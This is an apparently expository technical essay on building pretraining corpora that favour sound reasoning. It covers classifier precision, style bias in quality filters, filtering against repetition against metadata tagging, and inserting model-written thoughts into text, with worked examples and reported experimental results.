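A classifier can be right about nearly every page and still produce a mostly wrong selection. Suppose that 1 per cent of pages contain reasoning good enough to use. The classifier finds 90 per cent of them, which is its recall, and wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the rest. For a million pages:

| | Good reasoning | Not good enough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 |
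| Rejected | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 |

The classifier is right about 95 per cent of all pages. Its precision, the share of accepted pages that deserve it, is only

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.15$$

The proportion of good pages is still 15 times higher in the selection than in the original corpus, which may be a worthwhile improvement for pretraining, but the selection would be a poor set of examples to imitate in fine-tuning. To reach 90 per cent precision at the same recall, the classifier could accept only about one in a thousand bad pages.

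A stricter threshold raises precision but discards more good pages. If it accepts only half of the good pages and 0.5 per cent of the bad ones, precision rises to about 50 per cent. A second check can also raise precision. davanstrien recommends filtering with a small model first and using a large one only on the remaining pages, which in this example means 58,500 pages instead of a million. If the second model has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, precision rises to 77 per cent. If both models are biased towards scholarly prose, they will accept many of the same bad pages and the gain will be smaller.

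Experts could detect low precision by reading 200 of the accepted pages, which would take about 33 hours at ten minutes a page. Their estimate of precision would usually fall between 10 and 20 per cent. Recall is much harder to measure because only about one rejected page in 940 is good, so the experts would have to read thousands of rejected pages to find a handful of good ones.

Models can do a larger but less independent audit. Idahl and colleagues ran their classifier on 10,000 pages from each of the five quality tiers of Nemotron-CC, a web dataset from Nvidia. Even the top tier included marketing, thin content and incomplete pages. They had not yet tested whether filtering with their labels produces a better model.

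Wrong labels also weaken filters that remove text. Rathi and Radford (2026) found this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, where they tried to keep medical knowledge out of a model. The filter could still be highly effective if the model had enough training compute and they lowered the threshold, which caught more medical text but also removed more harmless text. A builder who wants to remove bad arguments could make the same trade.

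Rathi and Radford also found that removing individual tokens did less damage to related knowledge, such as biology, than removing whole documents. Labelling parts of a page might likewise preserve the rest of a good essay that has one bad paragraph, but bad inferences are much harder to spot than medical terms.

### Writing style and soundness

Some filters don't ask a model about quality at all. The builder collects a small trusted set, such as textbooks, and trains a classifier to tell it from ordinary web pages. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that an ideal classifier of this kind would give page x the score

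$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{trusted}}(x)}{p_{\text{trusted}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where the two terms are the probabilities of finding that page in the trusted set and on the web. Any feature that is more common in the trusted set can raise the score. In an invented example, half of the textbook passages have footnotes, compared with 1 per cent of web pages, while 80 per cent of the passages and 40 per cent of the web pages argue soundly. If the two features are independent, a footnote multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by 50, and a sound argument only doubles it. The classifier would rank a bad argument with footnotes above a good one without them.

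Filtering this way improved benchmark scores in experiments by Nait Saada and colleagues. They attribute the gain mainly to the removal of bad text, and conclude that the classifier measures something closer to similarity in style or subject than to general quality.

A classifier that copies a large model's labels can have the same weakness, because it learns whatever cues predict the label. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested this on 100,000 pages from FineWeb. They had a large Qwen model rewrite each page in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. Three classifiers for educational value all gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average than the originals. The FineWeb-Edu classifier's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49.

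With a pass mark of 3, just over 7 per cent of pages failed one of Nvidia's two classifiers in their original form but passed once rewritten in Wikipedia style. The figure was 5 per cent for Nvidia's other classifier and 6 per cent for FineWeb-Edu's, although the paper's abstract gives about 7 per cent for FineWeb-Edu's. These shares are large for filters that accept so few pages. If FineWeb-Edu's classifier normally accepts about a tenth of pages, another 6 per cent would mean that more than a third of the accepted pages had passed because of the rewriting.

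Some of those higher scores may be deserved, since a clearer page can be more educational, and the Qwen model may have changed some of the content. To see where the high scores came from, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had students rate 100 pages using the criteria Hugging Face had given Llama. On average, the students scored the pages 0.77 points lower than a newer Llama model did. The researchers had chosen pages whose scores changed most when rewritten, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller. But the result suggests that the large model's labels are partly at fault, and a small classifier trained to copy them will learn the same errors.

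Educational value is a different label from reasoning depth or technical correctness, and Hojel and colleagues did not report a test of this kind for their labels. A builder could run one by first rewriting the same arguments in several styles. A label that tracks soundness should stay the same, so if the camera argument scores higher as a journal abstract than as a forum post, the classifier is scoring the prose. The builder could then keep the style and break the argument, for instance by removing a premise it needs, and the label should get worse.

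## Filtering, repeating or tagging labelled text

Once every page has a label, a developer can drop the pages marked poor, show the model the good ones more often, or keep every page and add its label to the text. Each method has improved models in experiments. But almost all the labels in those experiments described a page's source or general quality, so the results are only indirect evidence about labels for sound reasoning.

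### Three training objectives

Let ℓ(x) be the usual next-token loss on document x, and c(x) its label. Filtering averages the loss over the good documents alone:

$$L_{\text{filter}} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{good}}}\sum_{x:\,c(x)=\text{good}} \ell(x)$$

Repetition keeps every document but gives it a weight w, the number of times the model sees it:

$$L_{\text{repeat}} = \frac{\sum_x w(c(x))\,\ell(x)}{\sum_x w(c(x))}$$

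Setting the weight of poor documents to zero turns this into filtering. Tagging leaves the weights alone and lets the model see the label while it predicts the text:

$$L_{\text{tag}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid c(x), x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Repetition changes the mixture less than one might expect. If good documents make up a fraction f of the corpus and the model sees each of them r times, their share becomes

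$$\frac{rf}{rf + 1 - f} = \frac{5 \times 0.1}{5 \times 0.1 + 0.9} \approx 0.36$$

for the best 10 per cent repeated five times. Nearly two-thirds of the training text is still the other kind. Raising the share to 90 per cent would take 81 repeats.

Filtering and tagging aim at the same result. If training fitted the corpus perfectly, a model trained on tagged text and prompted with the "good" tag would produce each text as often as it appears in the filtered corpus, so mistakes in the labels affect both methods. But the tagged model also learns from the pages that filtering removes, which contain facts, vocabulary and formulas that it can use elsewhere.

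### What filtering throws away

A filter can remove a lot of useful text. A standard set of rule-based filters would have removed 80 to 88 per cent of the web text on mathematics, code and science that the AI company Reflection chose to keep, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model.

With enough computing power, even text that looks worthless may be worth keeping. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions that kept between 2 and 50 per cent of it. For a model with 15 million parameters, four of the five gave a lower loss than the unfiltered sample, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample gave the lowest loss after enough passes. Larger models even benefited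 from extra pages whose words were in random order.

Filtering is still useful. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, training on unfiltered text might become the best choice at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. By the usual formula for training compute, that is roughly 300,000 times what Reflection used to pretrain Beam. Mohri and colleagues also mainly compared methods by loss, which can give a different ranking from tests of ability. Nait Saada and colleagues found that reweighting pages to resemble a trusted set gave a lower loss on that set than filtering did, but without filtering's gains on other tasks.

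Bad arguments may also be harder to deal with than junk. Mohri and colleagues say that false text that looks just like high-quality text could still do harm, though they didn't find much of it in Common Crawl. A polished bad argument is similar. A large model can learn that shuffled words are a separate kind of text, but a fallacy in a well-written essay gives it fewer clues.

### How often a model can reread a text

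*Repetition Mismatch* (2026) summarises a 2023 result that up to about four passes over a dataset are as good as new text, and that further passes help less and less. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes a formula in which the k-th pass over n tokens is worth nδᵏ⁻¹ new tokens. If δ is 0.9, five passes are worth 4.1n new tokens in total, and the total never exceeds 10n, however many passes are made. In that paper's experiments, too many passes did worse than the formula predicts because the loss began to rise.

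The best number of repeats depends on the kind of text. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on a set of specialised text for one to seven passes and filled the rest of the training budget with web pages. The loss on new mathematical text was lowest with about five passes. The best number was lower for Wikipedia, code and medical text. In general, more predictable text could be repeated more times, and the amount of unique text hardly affected the best number. Everyday arguments are probably less predictable than mathematics, so five passes may be too many for them.

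Repeating part of a corpus can also harm everything else the model learns. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) gave 10 per cent of the training tokens to repeated documents and varied how many times each document appeared. There was little harm from repeating many documents a few times, or from repeating a handful of documents thousands of times. A model with 344 million parameters did worst at between about 100 and 155 repeats, when it only matched an ordinary model trained with two-thirds of the computing power.

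That is far more than five, but the worst number of repeats fell almost in proportion as models grew. If the trend continued to 7 billion parameters, well beyond the models tested, it would be about eight. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models could take slightly more repeats, provided the total training text grew with the model. The studies measured different things, since Li and colleagues tested models on new text of the repeated kind, while Chudnovsky and colleagues repeated ordinary documents and tested models on text like the rest of the corpus. A builder who repeats well-argued essays should probably test models on both new essays of that kind and text like the rest of the corpus.

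Reflection sorted its English web pages into 20 tiers by general quality and kept the top nine. It showed the best pages only about twice, with an average of 1.5 times, which made training roughly 10 per cent more efficient than sampling evenly. With the repetition schedule fixed, replacing the classifier used for DCLM with Reflection's own made training on general web text 35 per cent more efficient. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) trained its models for four passes over about 570 billion high-quality tokens.

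Small trials can easily lead to wrong conclusions about repetition. Suppose a collection of one billion tokens makes up 10 per cent of the training text. In a trial with 10 billion tokens, the model trains on the collection once, but in a full run with a trillion tokens it trains on it 100 times. Reflection shrinks each dataset in proportion for its trials, so that the number of passes stays about the same.

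### How tagging works

A builder who wants to tag text for soundness would do the following:

1. Put the label before each document, for instance "Reasoning: sound".
2. Train the model to predict the document given the label. The label's own tokens usually don't count towards the loss.
3. Finish training on ordinary documents without labels, so that the model still works when nobody supplies one.
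4. When using the model, put "Reasoning: sound" before the question.

A model without labels has to guess what kind of text it is continuing. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write its prediction as a sum over the possible labels:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_c p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c)\;p(c \mid x_{<t})$$

Here x_{<t} is the text so far. Suppose that careful articles about coffee continue with the cautious sentence 95 per cent of the time, and careless ones 10 per cent of the time. If the model assigns a 30 per cent probability to the article being careful, it gives the cautious sentence a probability of 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 0.36. If a sloppy prompt lowers that 30 per cent to 10 per cent, the probability of the cautious sentence falls to about 0.19. Supplying the label "careful" removes this uncertainty and raises the probability to 0.95.

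The main argument for tagging is that a model trained on thousands of fallacies labelled "unsound" can learn what they look like and to expect them after that label. It doesn't have to write them when someone asks for sound reasoning. Researchers had already used the same method with labels for human preferences.

The last stretch of training, which has no labels, partly undoes this separation because it teaches the model to write the usual mixture of good and bad reasoning when there is no label. To get sound reasoning by default, a developer could automatically add the label for good reasoning to every prompt or use only well-argued text in the last stretch.

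The rest of the prompt can also outweigh a label written in the text. If a user pastes in three pages of bad argument, the label "sound" is one word among thousands. Castillo and colleagues therefore feed labels to the model through a separate channel that the text can't alter. When they compared models of about 400 million parameters, this version was easier to steer and harder to divert than one with the usual design. Its labels describe features of the upcoming text, but the study didn't test a label for sound reasoning.

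### Labels that name the website

The easiest label to obtain is the name of the website a page came from. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put this name before every document for the first 90 per cent of training and left it out for the last 10 per cent. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens from DCLM. Without any label at test time, it averaged 56.7 per cent on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training, which took 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7.

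The unlabelled stretch at the end of training was important, because a model trained with labels throughout averaged only 50.3 when tested without them. Mixing in 10 per cent of unlabelled documents from the start gave 56.4, nearly as good as leaving them to the end.

Gao and colleagues also tried filtering. Training on the top 70 per cent of a larger sample of DCLM gave an average score of 56.0. The comparison is somewhat unfair to filtering, because DCLM's makers had already used the same classifier to select its text. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise.

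Replacing each website's name with a random code worked just as well, with an average of 56.7. Evidently, the labels only had to show which pages came from the same site. Short topic descriptions written by another model gave 56.6, but producing them took about as much GPU time as training the model. Gao and colleagues suggest that labels may help a model identify which groups of pages are most useful, or simply organise what it learns.

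The model also did better when the prompt asked for a particular kind of text. Its average score rose to 57.2 when Gao and colleagues began each test with a made-up website name that suited it. On one set of common-sense questions, with no worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 54.7 per cent without a website name, 60.9 with the name of a trivia site and 53.6 with the name of the message board 4chan. A model given ordinary training gained almost nothing from the made-up names, so the tagged model had learned to use them during its training.

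### Fine and coarse labels

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, compared different labels on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They left out the label for 10 per cent of the text throughout training, and tested the models with an empty one. The last column shows how much text each model needed to match ordinary training on all 100 billion tokens:

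| Label before the document | Average over nine benchmarks | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 100 billion |
| Full web address | 47.7 | 60 billion |
| Educational score, from 25 to 50 | 47.3 | 60 billion |
| Educational score, from 3 to 5 | 46.6 | No saving |
| Subject and format, in a model's own words | 47.3 | 80 billion |
| Subject and format, from a fixed list | 46.7 | No saving |

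Scores rise slowly late in training, so the saving of 40 billion tokens corresponds to a gain of only a point or less. Some of that gain may not depend on the labels' content. Putting the same five new symbols before every document raised the average to 47.1. Fan and colleagues found that the model's attention to these symbols varied with a page's quality, so it had apparently learned a rough quality label without being given one.

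They conclude that labels have to be fine-grained to help. The coarse educational score had only three values, because FineWeb-Edu had already dropped everything below 3. But the number of values can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed list allowed 576 combinations of subject and format, compared with 26 values for the fine educational score, and still gave no gain.

Using the web address and the fine educational score together made the model learn faster at first, but by the end it was no better than a model trained the ordinary way. The labels partly overlap, since a web address reveals something about a page's quality. That would explain why the score added nothing to the address, but not why the address stopped helping. Fan and colleagues report that the model didn't use either label consistently, but they don't establish why. The model may have relied so heavily on the labels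 that it did worse when they were empty.

The label's position also mattered. When Fan and colleagues put labels after the document, so that the model had to predict them, the coarse educational score helped, giving an average of 47.1, but the fine one barely did, at 46.8. The model became very accurate at predicting the fine score, and the researchers suspect this came at the expense of other skills.

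Coarse labels can work when the prompt asks for them. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) had a model grade documents on mathematics and code in five levels, from "low" to "high", and put the grade before the text. They pretrained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on a corpus with grades on about 15 per cent of the data. It averaged 48.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 43.1 for ordinary training, and its score on MATH rose from 42.2 to 53.9. They tried the same set of labels in both models' prompts, so the prompt wording alone doesn't explain the gain.

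In related runs, the advantage nearly disappeared when Cui and colleagues left the label out of the prompt. This could explain why Fan and colleagues, who tested with an empty label, saw no gain from coarse scores. Labels for soundness would probably be coarse too, so a builder should expect to need them in the prompt.

### The cost on short prompts

Labels can also stop a model from learning to recognise a kind of text for itself. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) showed this with artificial languages. A program built each sequence in five stages and chose between two sets of grammar rules at each stage, which gives 32 possible grammars. The label gave the choices for none, one, three or all five stages. Half the training sequences had the label and half had blanks in its place.

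The researchers then gave the models the start of a sequence, without a label, and checked whether they could complete it grammatically:

| Stages revealed in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% |

Castillo and colleagues' formula helps to explain the collapse. To continue an unlabelled text, a model has to predict how each kind of text goes on, p(x_t | x_{<t}, c), and infer which kind the text probably is, p(c | x_{<t}). Labelled examples give it good practice at the prediction, but the label supplies the answer to the inference. Higuchi and colleagues tried to identify the grammar from the models' internal activity. After five tokens, their accuracy was about chance for the models trained with three or five stages revealed. These models had mostly caught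 up after 50 or 100 tokens, when the sequence contained enough evidence.

Without labels, all four models had nearly the same average next-token loss, so a builder who watched only this usual measure would have missed the problem. Gao and colleagues' main tests might not have detected it either, because each prompt included five worked examples, which gave the model plenty of context.

A model trained on soundness labels might handle a short prompt such as "Does coffee prolong life?" worse than an ordinary model if the user doesn't add a label. The disadvantage may be smaller in practice, because Higuchi and colleagues used artificial languages much simpler than English and didn't try a final stretch of training without labels. If the user supplies the label, the model doesn't have to guess it.

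### Testing a label for soundness

Other projects have used similar labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a large language model, describes labels for each text's type, language, subject and source. *MAPLE* (2026) found a modest but consistent benefit from keeping the source and location of news articles. None of this information shows whether an argument is sound.

Cui and colleagues' grades don't show it either. They cover writing style, expertise, educational value, factual density and accuracy, and efficiency. One document they graded is a school worksheet on "If I live in Los Angeles, then I live in California", which explains that the converse is false and the contrapositive is true. Its reasoning has no errors, but it got 3 out of 5 because of its plain style and elementary content.

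Their fine-tuning experiment comes closest to testing soundness. A model chose which of two worked answers would better teach a model to reason, considering whether each step followed from the one before, whether the answer was right, how long it was and how hard the problem was. The researchers turned these choices into five grades. Training with the grades gave an average score of 46.1, compared with 45.4 for the general-quality grades and 43.7 with no grades. We can't tell how much of the gain came from judging the logic.

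A direct test could start with pairs of arguments on the same subject, of the same length and in the same style, one sound and one flawed. Generated arguments and their invalid twins would do for a cheap trial, followed by everyday arguments that experts have rated. Researchers would mix the pairs into ordinary text and train copies of the same model with equal computing power, changing only how they used the labels:

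- all the arguments, without labels
- only the sound arguments
- all the arguments, with the sound ones repeated
- all the arguments, labelled "sound" or "unsound"
- all the arguments, with those labels shuffled at random
- all the arguments, labelled for educational value

They would test every model on fields and task types missing from the pairs, using both short and long prompts, and would test the labelled models with each label and with none. The shuffled labels would show how much a model gains just from having a label in front of the text. The educational labels would show whether labelling for general quality works as well as labelling for soundness.

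To show that the labels help, the model trained with them would have to reason better, when prompted for "sound" reasoning, than the one trained without them. A large gap between its results on "sound" and "unsound" prompts wouldn't be enough, since it could produce that gap by reasoning worse on request. If the labelled model also beat the one trained only on sound arguments, that would suggest it had learned something from the flawed ones.

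The test would have to be large, because many of the gains from labels so far are only a point or two. With 1,000 questions and models that get about 60 per cent right, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Detecting a gain of two points with reasonable confidence would take around 5,000 questions, plus several training runs of each model to rule out a lucky run.

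## Writing missing reasoning into existing text

Filters and tags can only sort reasoning that a text already contains. When writers have left their reasoning out, a model can add it, which is called thought augmentation. This is far cheaper than paying people to record their thoughts, and in several experiments it made models much better at mathematics. But part of the gain comes from knowledge already in the model that writes the thoughts, and the added reasoning can fit the text well yet differ from the writer's own.

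### Thoughts between the passages

At Meta, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, cut a corpus into chunks and had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b insert thoughts wherever they seemed useful. A chunk c becomes

$$\tilde{c} = [x_1, \tau_1, x_2, \tau_2, \dots, x_K, \tau_K]$$

where each x is a piece of the original text and each τ is a thought. Joining the x's gives back c exactly, so the source keeps every word. Here is an invented example with K = 2:

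- x₁: "The council put speed cameras on the 20 roads with the most crashes last year, and crashes there have fallen by a third."
- τ₁: "The council chose these roads after a bad year, so crashes would probably have fallen anyway. To see what the cameras did, someone would have to look at roads without them."
- x₂: "The town's statistician has asked for figures from all the other roads."
- τ₂: "If luck explains the fall, crashes on those roads should have gone up a little."

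The model trains on the whole sequence, including the thoughts, with the usual next-token loss. This trains it to write a thought from the text so far and to continue the text given that thought.

### Choosing thoughts by perplexity

A model can easily write a fluent thought that explains nothing. One way to catch this is to check whether the thought makes the next passage easier to predict. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a continuation y of L tokens, after a context c and a thought a, it is

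$$\text{PPL}(y \mid c, a) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{q=1}^{L}\log p(y_q \mid c, a, y_1,\dots,y_{q-1})\right)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

Suppose the model has to predict the words "the other roads" in x₂. Without τ₁, it gives the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.1. Their product is 0.001, so the perplexity is the cube root of 1/0.001, or 10. With τ₁, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.08 and 0.2, the product is 0.008, and the perplexity falls to 5.

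Que, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *REER-PT*, used this test to add notes to a corpus of 23 billion tokens:

1. They ranked the sentences in each document by perplexity and looked for the hardest ones, aiming for about one per 1,000 tokens.
2. A model checked whether each hard sentence could be inferred from the text before it. No amount of thought will predict an arbitrary name or date.
3. The model wrote several notes to go before the sentence, typically of 500 to 1,000 words, in the style of notes on a book. It discarded any that repeated or closely paraphrased what came next.
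4. It rewrote the remaining notes a paragraph at a time, and the researchers kept whichever version gave the lowest perplexity.
5. They inserted the best note only if it gave a lower perplexity than no note at all.

The notes brought the corpus to 42 billion tokens. Perplexity on the passages after the notes fell from 24.8 to 20.5. Some drop was certain because the researchers kept only notes that lowered perplexity. The notes had already reduced it to 21.9 before any rewriting, so the search in step 4 accounts for about a third of the improvement.

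Searching for low perplexity also rewards notes that give the answer away. A note such as "The statistician will now ask about the other roads" would make x₂ very easy to predict but teach the model nothing. Que and colleagues screened for such leaks before the rewriting step, but that step rewards them most strongly. They report that only 0.05 per cent of the 13-word sequences in the final notes also appear in the source document, which rules out extensive verbatim copying but not paraphrasing.

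To see whether the notes help a model learn, they trained two 680-million-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of general text plus either the original corpus or the version with notes. The model trained with notes did better on 11 of 14 benchmarks. Its largest gains were 2.07 points each on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and GPQA-Diamond, where that amounts to about four of the 198 questions. It gained 1.5 points on MATH.

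All three programming scores fell, by 1.8 to 2.7 points. Que and colleagues suspect that notes in the middle of code taught the model to mix explanations into its programs. The model with notes also trained on about 4 per cent more tokens, and a different model had written the notes. With only two training runs, we can't separate those advantages from the value of the reasoning. The researchers also didn't train a model on the unrefined notes, which would have shown whether choosing by perplexity was worth the effort.

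### How much comes from the teacher

When a strong model writes thoughts for a weak one, the weak model may simply be learning what the strong one knows. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, tested this more carefully than most. They continued the training of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages. GPT-4o-mini, a much stronger model from OpenAI, wrote a thought for every passage of about eight sentences, which added 1.1 billion tokens. Each version of TinyLlama had a budget of 8 billion training tokens, so most versions read their text several times. Scores in per cent:

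| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The 480 million tokens alone | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 8 billion different tokens from the same source | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini | 11.1 | 12.4 |
| Paraphrases with reasoning steps added | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Original text and thoughts, but not paired | 22.4 | 20.2 |
| Original text with each thought in its place | 25.4 | 33.6 |

TinyLlama learned more from 480 million tokens with thoughts than from nearly 17 times as much fresh text. However, GPT-4o-mini also wrote the paraphrases and included reasoning steps in them. The paraphrases alone account for about 14 of the 20 points gained on MATH and 15 of the 28 gained on GSM8K, so much of the benefit seems to come from training on a stronger model's reasoning in any form.

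Putting each thought next to its passage added 3 points on MATH and 13 on GSM8K. The model also needed prompting to use what it had learned. When the worked examples in the prompt gave their reasoning as plain text instead of marked thoughts, the scores fell to 20.3 on MATH and 23.0 on GSM8K.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, training two 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. The first was trained on ordinary educational and mathematical web pages. The second was trained on about a third as many pages, each followed by text Qwen3-8B had written as an imagined expert's thoughts about the page. The second model averaged 43.9 per cent on five benchmarks, compared with 26.2 for the first, and scored 50.1 on GSM8K, compared with 19.2. It needed a third as many training tokens to match the first model.

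Those token counts exclude the roughly 20,000 A100 GPU-hours used to write the thoughts. By the usual formula, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes around 11,000 of these GPU-hours, assuming the chips run at 40 per cent of their peak speed. So for the first model, using a third as many tokens saves almost no computation. Later models can reuse the thoughts without repeating that work, and a developer who has run out of good text may think the extra computation worthwhile.

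The teacher also began with a large advantage, because developers train models like Qwen3-8B on more than 10 trillion tokens. One result suggests that other factors matter more than the teacher's strength. In a separate test on a smaller Llama model, Wang and colleagues compared thoughts from a 7-billion-parameter writer and a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The smaller writer's thoughts led to higher scores on six of eight benchmarks and a lower score on one. Still, both writers had learned to reason by imitating the same much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, so either could have passed on its reasoning patterns.

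Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, controlled for extra training time by training the ordinary model until more passes over the data no longer helped. The model had 300 million parameters, and the data was only 200 million tokens of general web text. They then had Llama 3.1 8B insert 32 thoughts into each document. The model trained on these documents had a loss on unseen web pages as low as they would expect from ordinary training on 1.8 times as much text. Adding 32 paraphrases of each document instead was equivalent to training on 1.48 times as much text.

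They also repeated the comparison with a learner five times as large, and it benefited more from the thoughts. This suggests that the thoughts didn't help only because the learner was so much weaker than its teacher, since a stronger learner should then have benefited less. But the larger learner was still much smaller than Llama 3.1 8B and had been trained on far less text, so this doesn't fully rule out the teacher's influence.

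A model that has already seen plenty of reasoning may gain little. Tan and colleagues continued training Llama-3-8B on 10.5 billion tokens, with or without thoughts, and then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The model averaged 34.8 per cent on five benchmarks with thoughts and 16.5 without. Before any reinforcement learning, the GSM8K score of Qwen3-8B, a stronger starting model, fell from 90.7 to 82.2 after training on ordinary text and to 63.9 after training on text with thoughts.

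Part of Llama's gain probably comes from learning how to present an answer. Tan and colleagues measured its original GSM8K score as 1.2 per cent, but Wang and colleagues got 47.0 per cent from the closely related Llama-3.1-8B by putting five worked examples in the prompt.

### Models that write their own thoughts

The clearest way to rule out a teacher's knowledge is to do without the teacher. Ruan and colleagues nearly managed this. They taught TinyLlama to write thoughts from a small set of GPT-4o-mini's examples, then had it write thoughts for 1.92 billion tokens of new text. For each passage x it wrote four candidate thoughts, and the researchers picked one at random with weights

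$$w = \frac{p(z)\,p(x \mid z)}{q(z \mid x)}$$

Here p(z) is the probability of having the thought z before seeing the passage x, p(x | z) measures how well the thought predicts the passage, and q(z | x) is the probability of writing the thought after seeing the passage.

This formula discourages leaks. In an example with unrealistically large probabilities, a general remark about luck has p(z) = 0.02, p(x | z) = 0.3 and q(z | x) = 0.04, so its weight is 0.15. A thought that states outright what the statistician will do has p(x | z) = 0.9, but it is unlikely to occur to anyone in advance, so p(z) is only 0.001. With q(z | x) = 0.03, its weight is 0.03. The remark about luck is five times as likely to be chosen, although the other thought predicts the passage better.

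Ruan and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original TinyLlama on the chosen thoughts, used that copy to write better ones, and repeated the process. Scores on MATH rose for three rounds and stayed above those of a model trained repeatedly on the original text for the same number of tokens, though that comparison again leaves out the compute used to write the thoughts. Scores on GSM8K fell each round unless the researchers fine-tuned the model on similar problems. They suspect that training on so much mathematical text had made the model worse at handling ordinary language.

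*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) has a model reason before guessing the next token of an ordinary document and rewards it if the guess is right. This turns any text into a source of checkable questions, but a thought that raises the right token's probability from 2 to 8 per cent usually gets no reward, because the model will still guess something else.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward the improvement itself. For a thought c before the token x_t, the reward is

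$$r(c) = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where the second term comes from a slightly older, averaged copy of the model that predicts the token without thinking. Going from 2 to 8 per cent earns log 4, or about 1.39. A thought that lowers the probability to 1 per cent gets −0.69. The model writes 16 thoughts at the same point, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. It can't leak the answer on purpose, because it writes each thought before seeing the next token.

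Writing so many thoughts is expensive, so Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied the reward to one random token per document and compared the result with ordinary training that used equal computing power. The model was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the scores are averages over mathematics and science benchmarks:

| Further training | Tokens of text | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34.2 |
| Ordinary, same text | 170 million | 35.0 |
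| Ordinary, same computing power | 6 billion | 38.0 |
| Rewarded thoughts | 170 million | 43.4 |
| Rewarded thoughts, on web pages instead | 170 million | 42.1 |

This is the best evidence that neither a teacher nor extra computation is needed to explain the whole gain. Text written to teach reasoning isn't essential either, since ordinary web pages worked nearly as well.

Some of the gain may come from a habit of reasoning at length before answering, which ordinary training on documents doesn't encourage. In a related run, the model trained with rewarded thoughts was 5.2 points ahead of the one with ordinary training. The lead fell to 2.6 points after both went through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The model with ordinary training had apparently learned from these later stages part of what the other had already learned from rewarded thoughts.

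Tan and colleagues reward longer predictions. Their model writes a thought, then a whole continuation, and gpt-oss-120b judges whether the continuation matches the original well enough. This stage raised Llama's average after the final reinforcement learning from 34.8 to 38.4 per cent. It also undid most of the damage to Qwen3-8B, bringing its GSM8K score back to 89.1. Its GPQA-Diamond score rose from the original 38.8 to 42.5, but the four mathematics scores ended within about two points of their original values. Because the judge is a stronger model, this result doesn't rule out a teacher's influence, whereas the experiment by Hatamizadeh and colleagues does.

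### Good predictions of bad arguments

None of these experiments compared the inserted thoughts with what the writers were thinking. The statistician in the example may have asked for the other figures because a form required them. An inserted thought about luck would still make the request easier to predict, so it would pass a perplexity test. Ruan and colleagues' result with unpaired thoughts suggests that a thought should fit its passage, at least for word problems, but a false explanation can fit too.

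This may not matter much for training. Learning to consider luck when reading about speed cameras is useful to a model, whatever the statistician's motive was. The same goes for Gowers's motivated proofs, which are also reconstructions. But a thought-writer that sees how the passage ends is unlikely to include a false start.

Unsound text is a bigger problem. Suppose the document continues, "This proves that the cameras prevent crashes", and the model gives "proves" a probability of 0.1. The thought "crashes fell after the cameras went up, so the cameras must be the cause" might raise that to 0.3, which would earn a reward of 1.10 under Hatamizadeh and colleagues' rule. The better thought, that crashes would probably have fallen anyway, might lower the probability to 0.02 and earn −1.61. Que and colleagues' method would also keep the first thought and discard the second.

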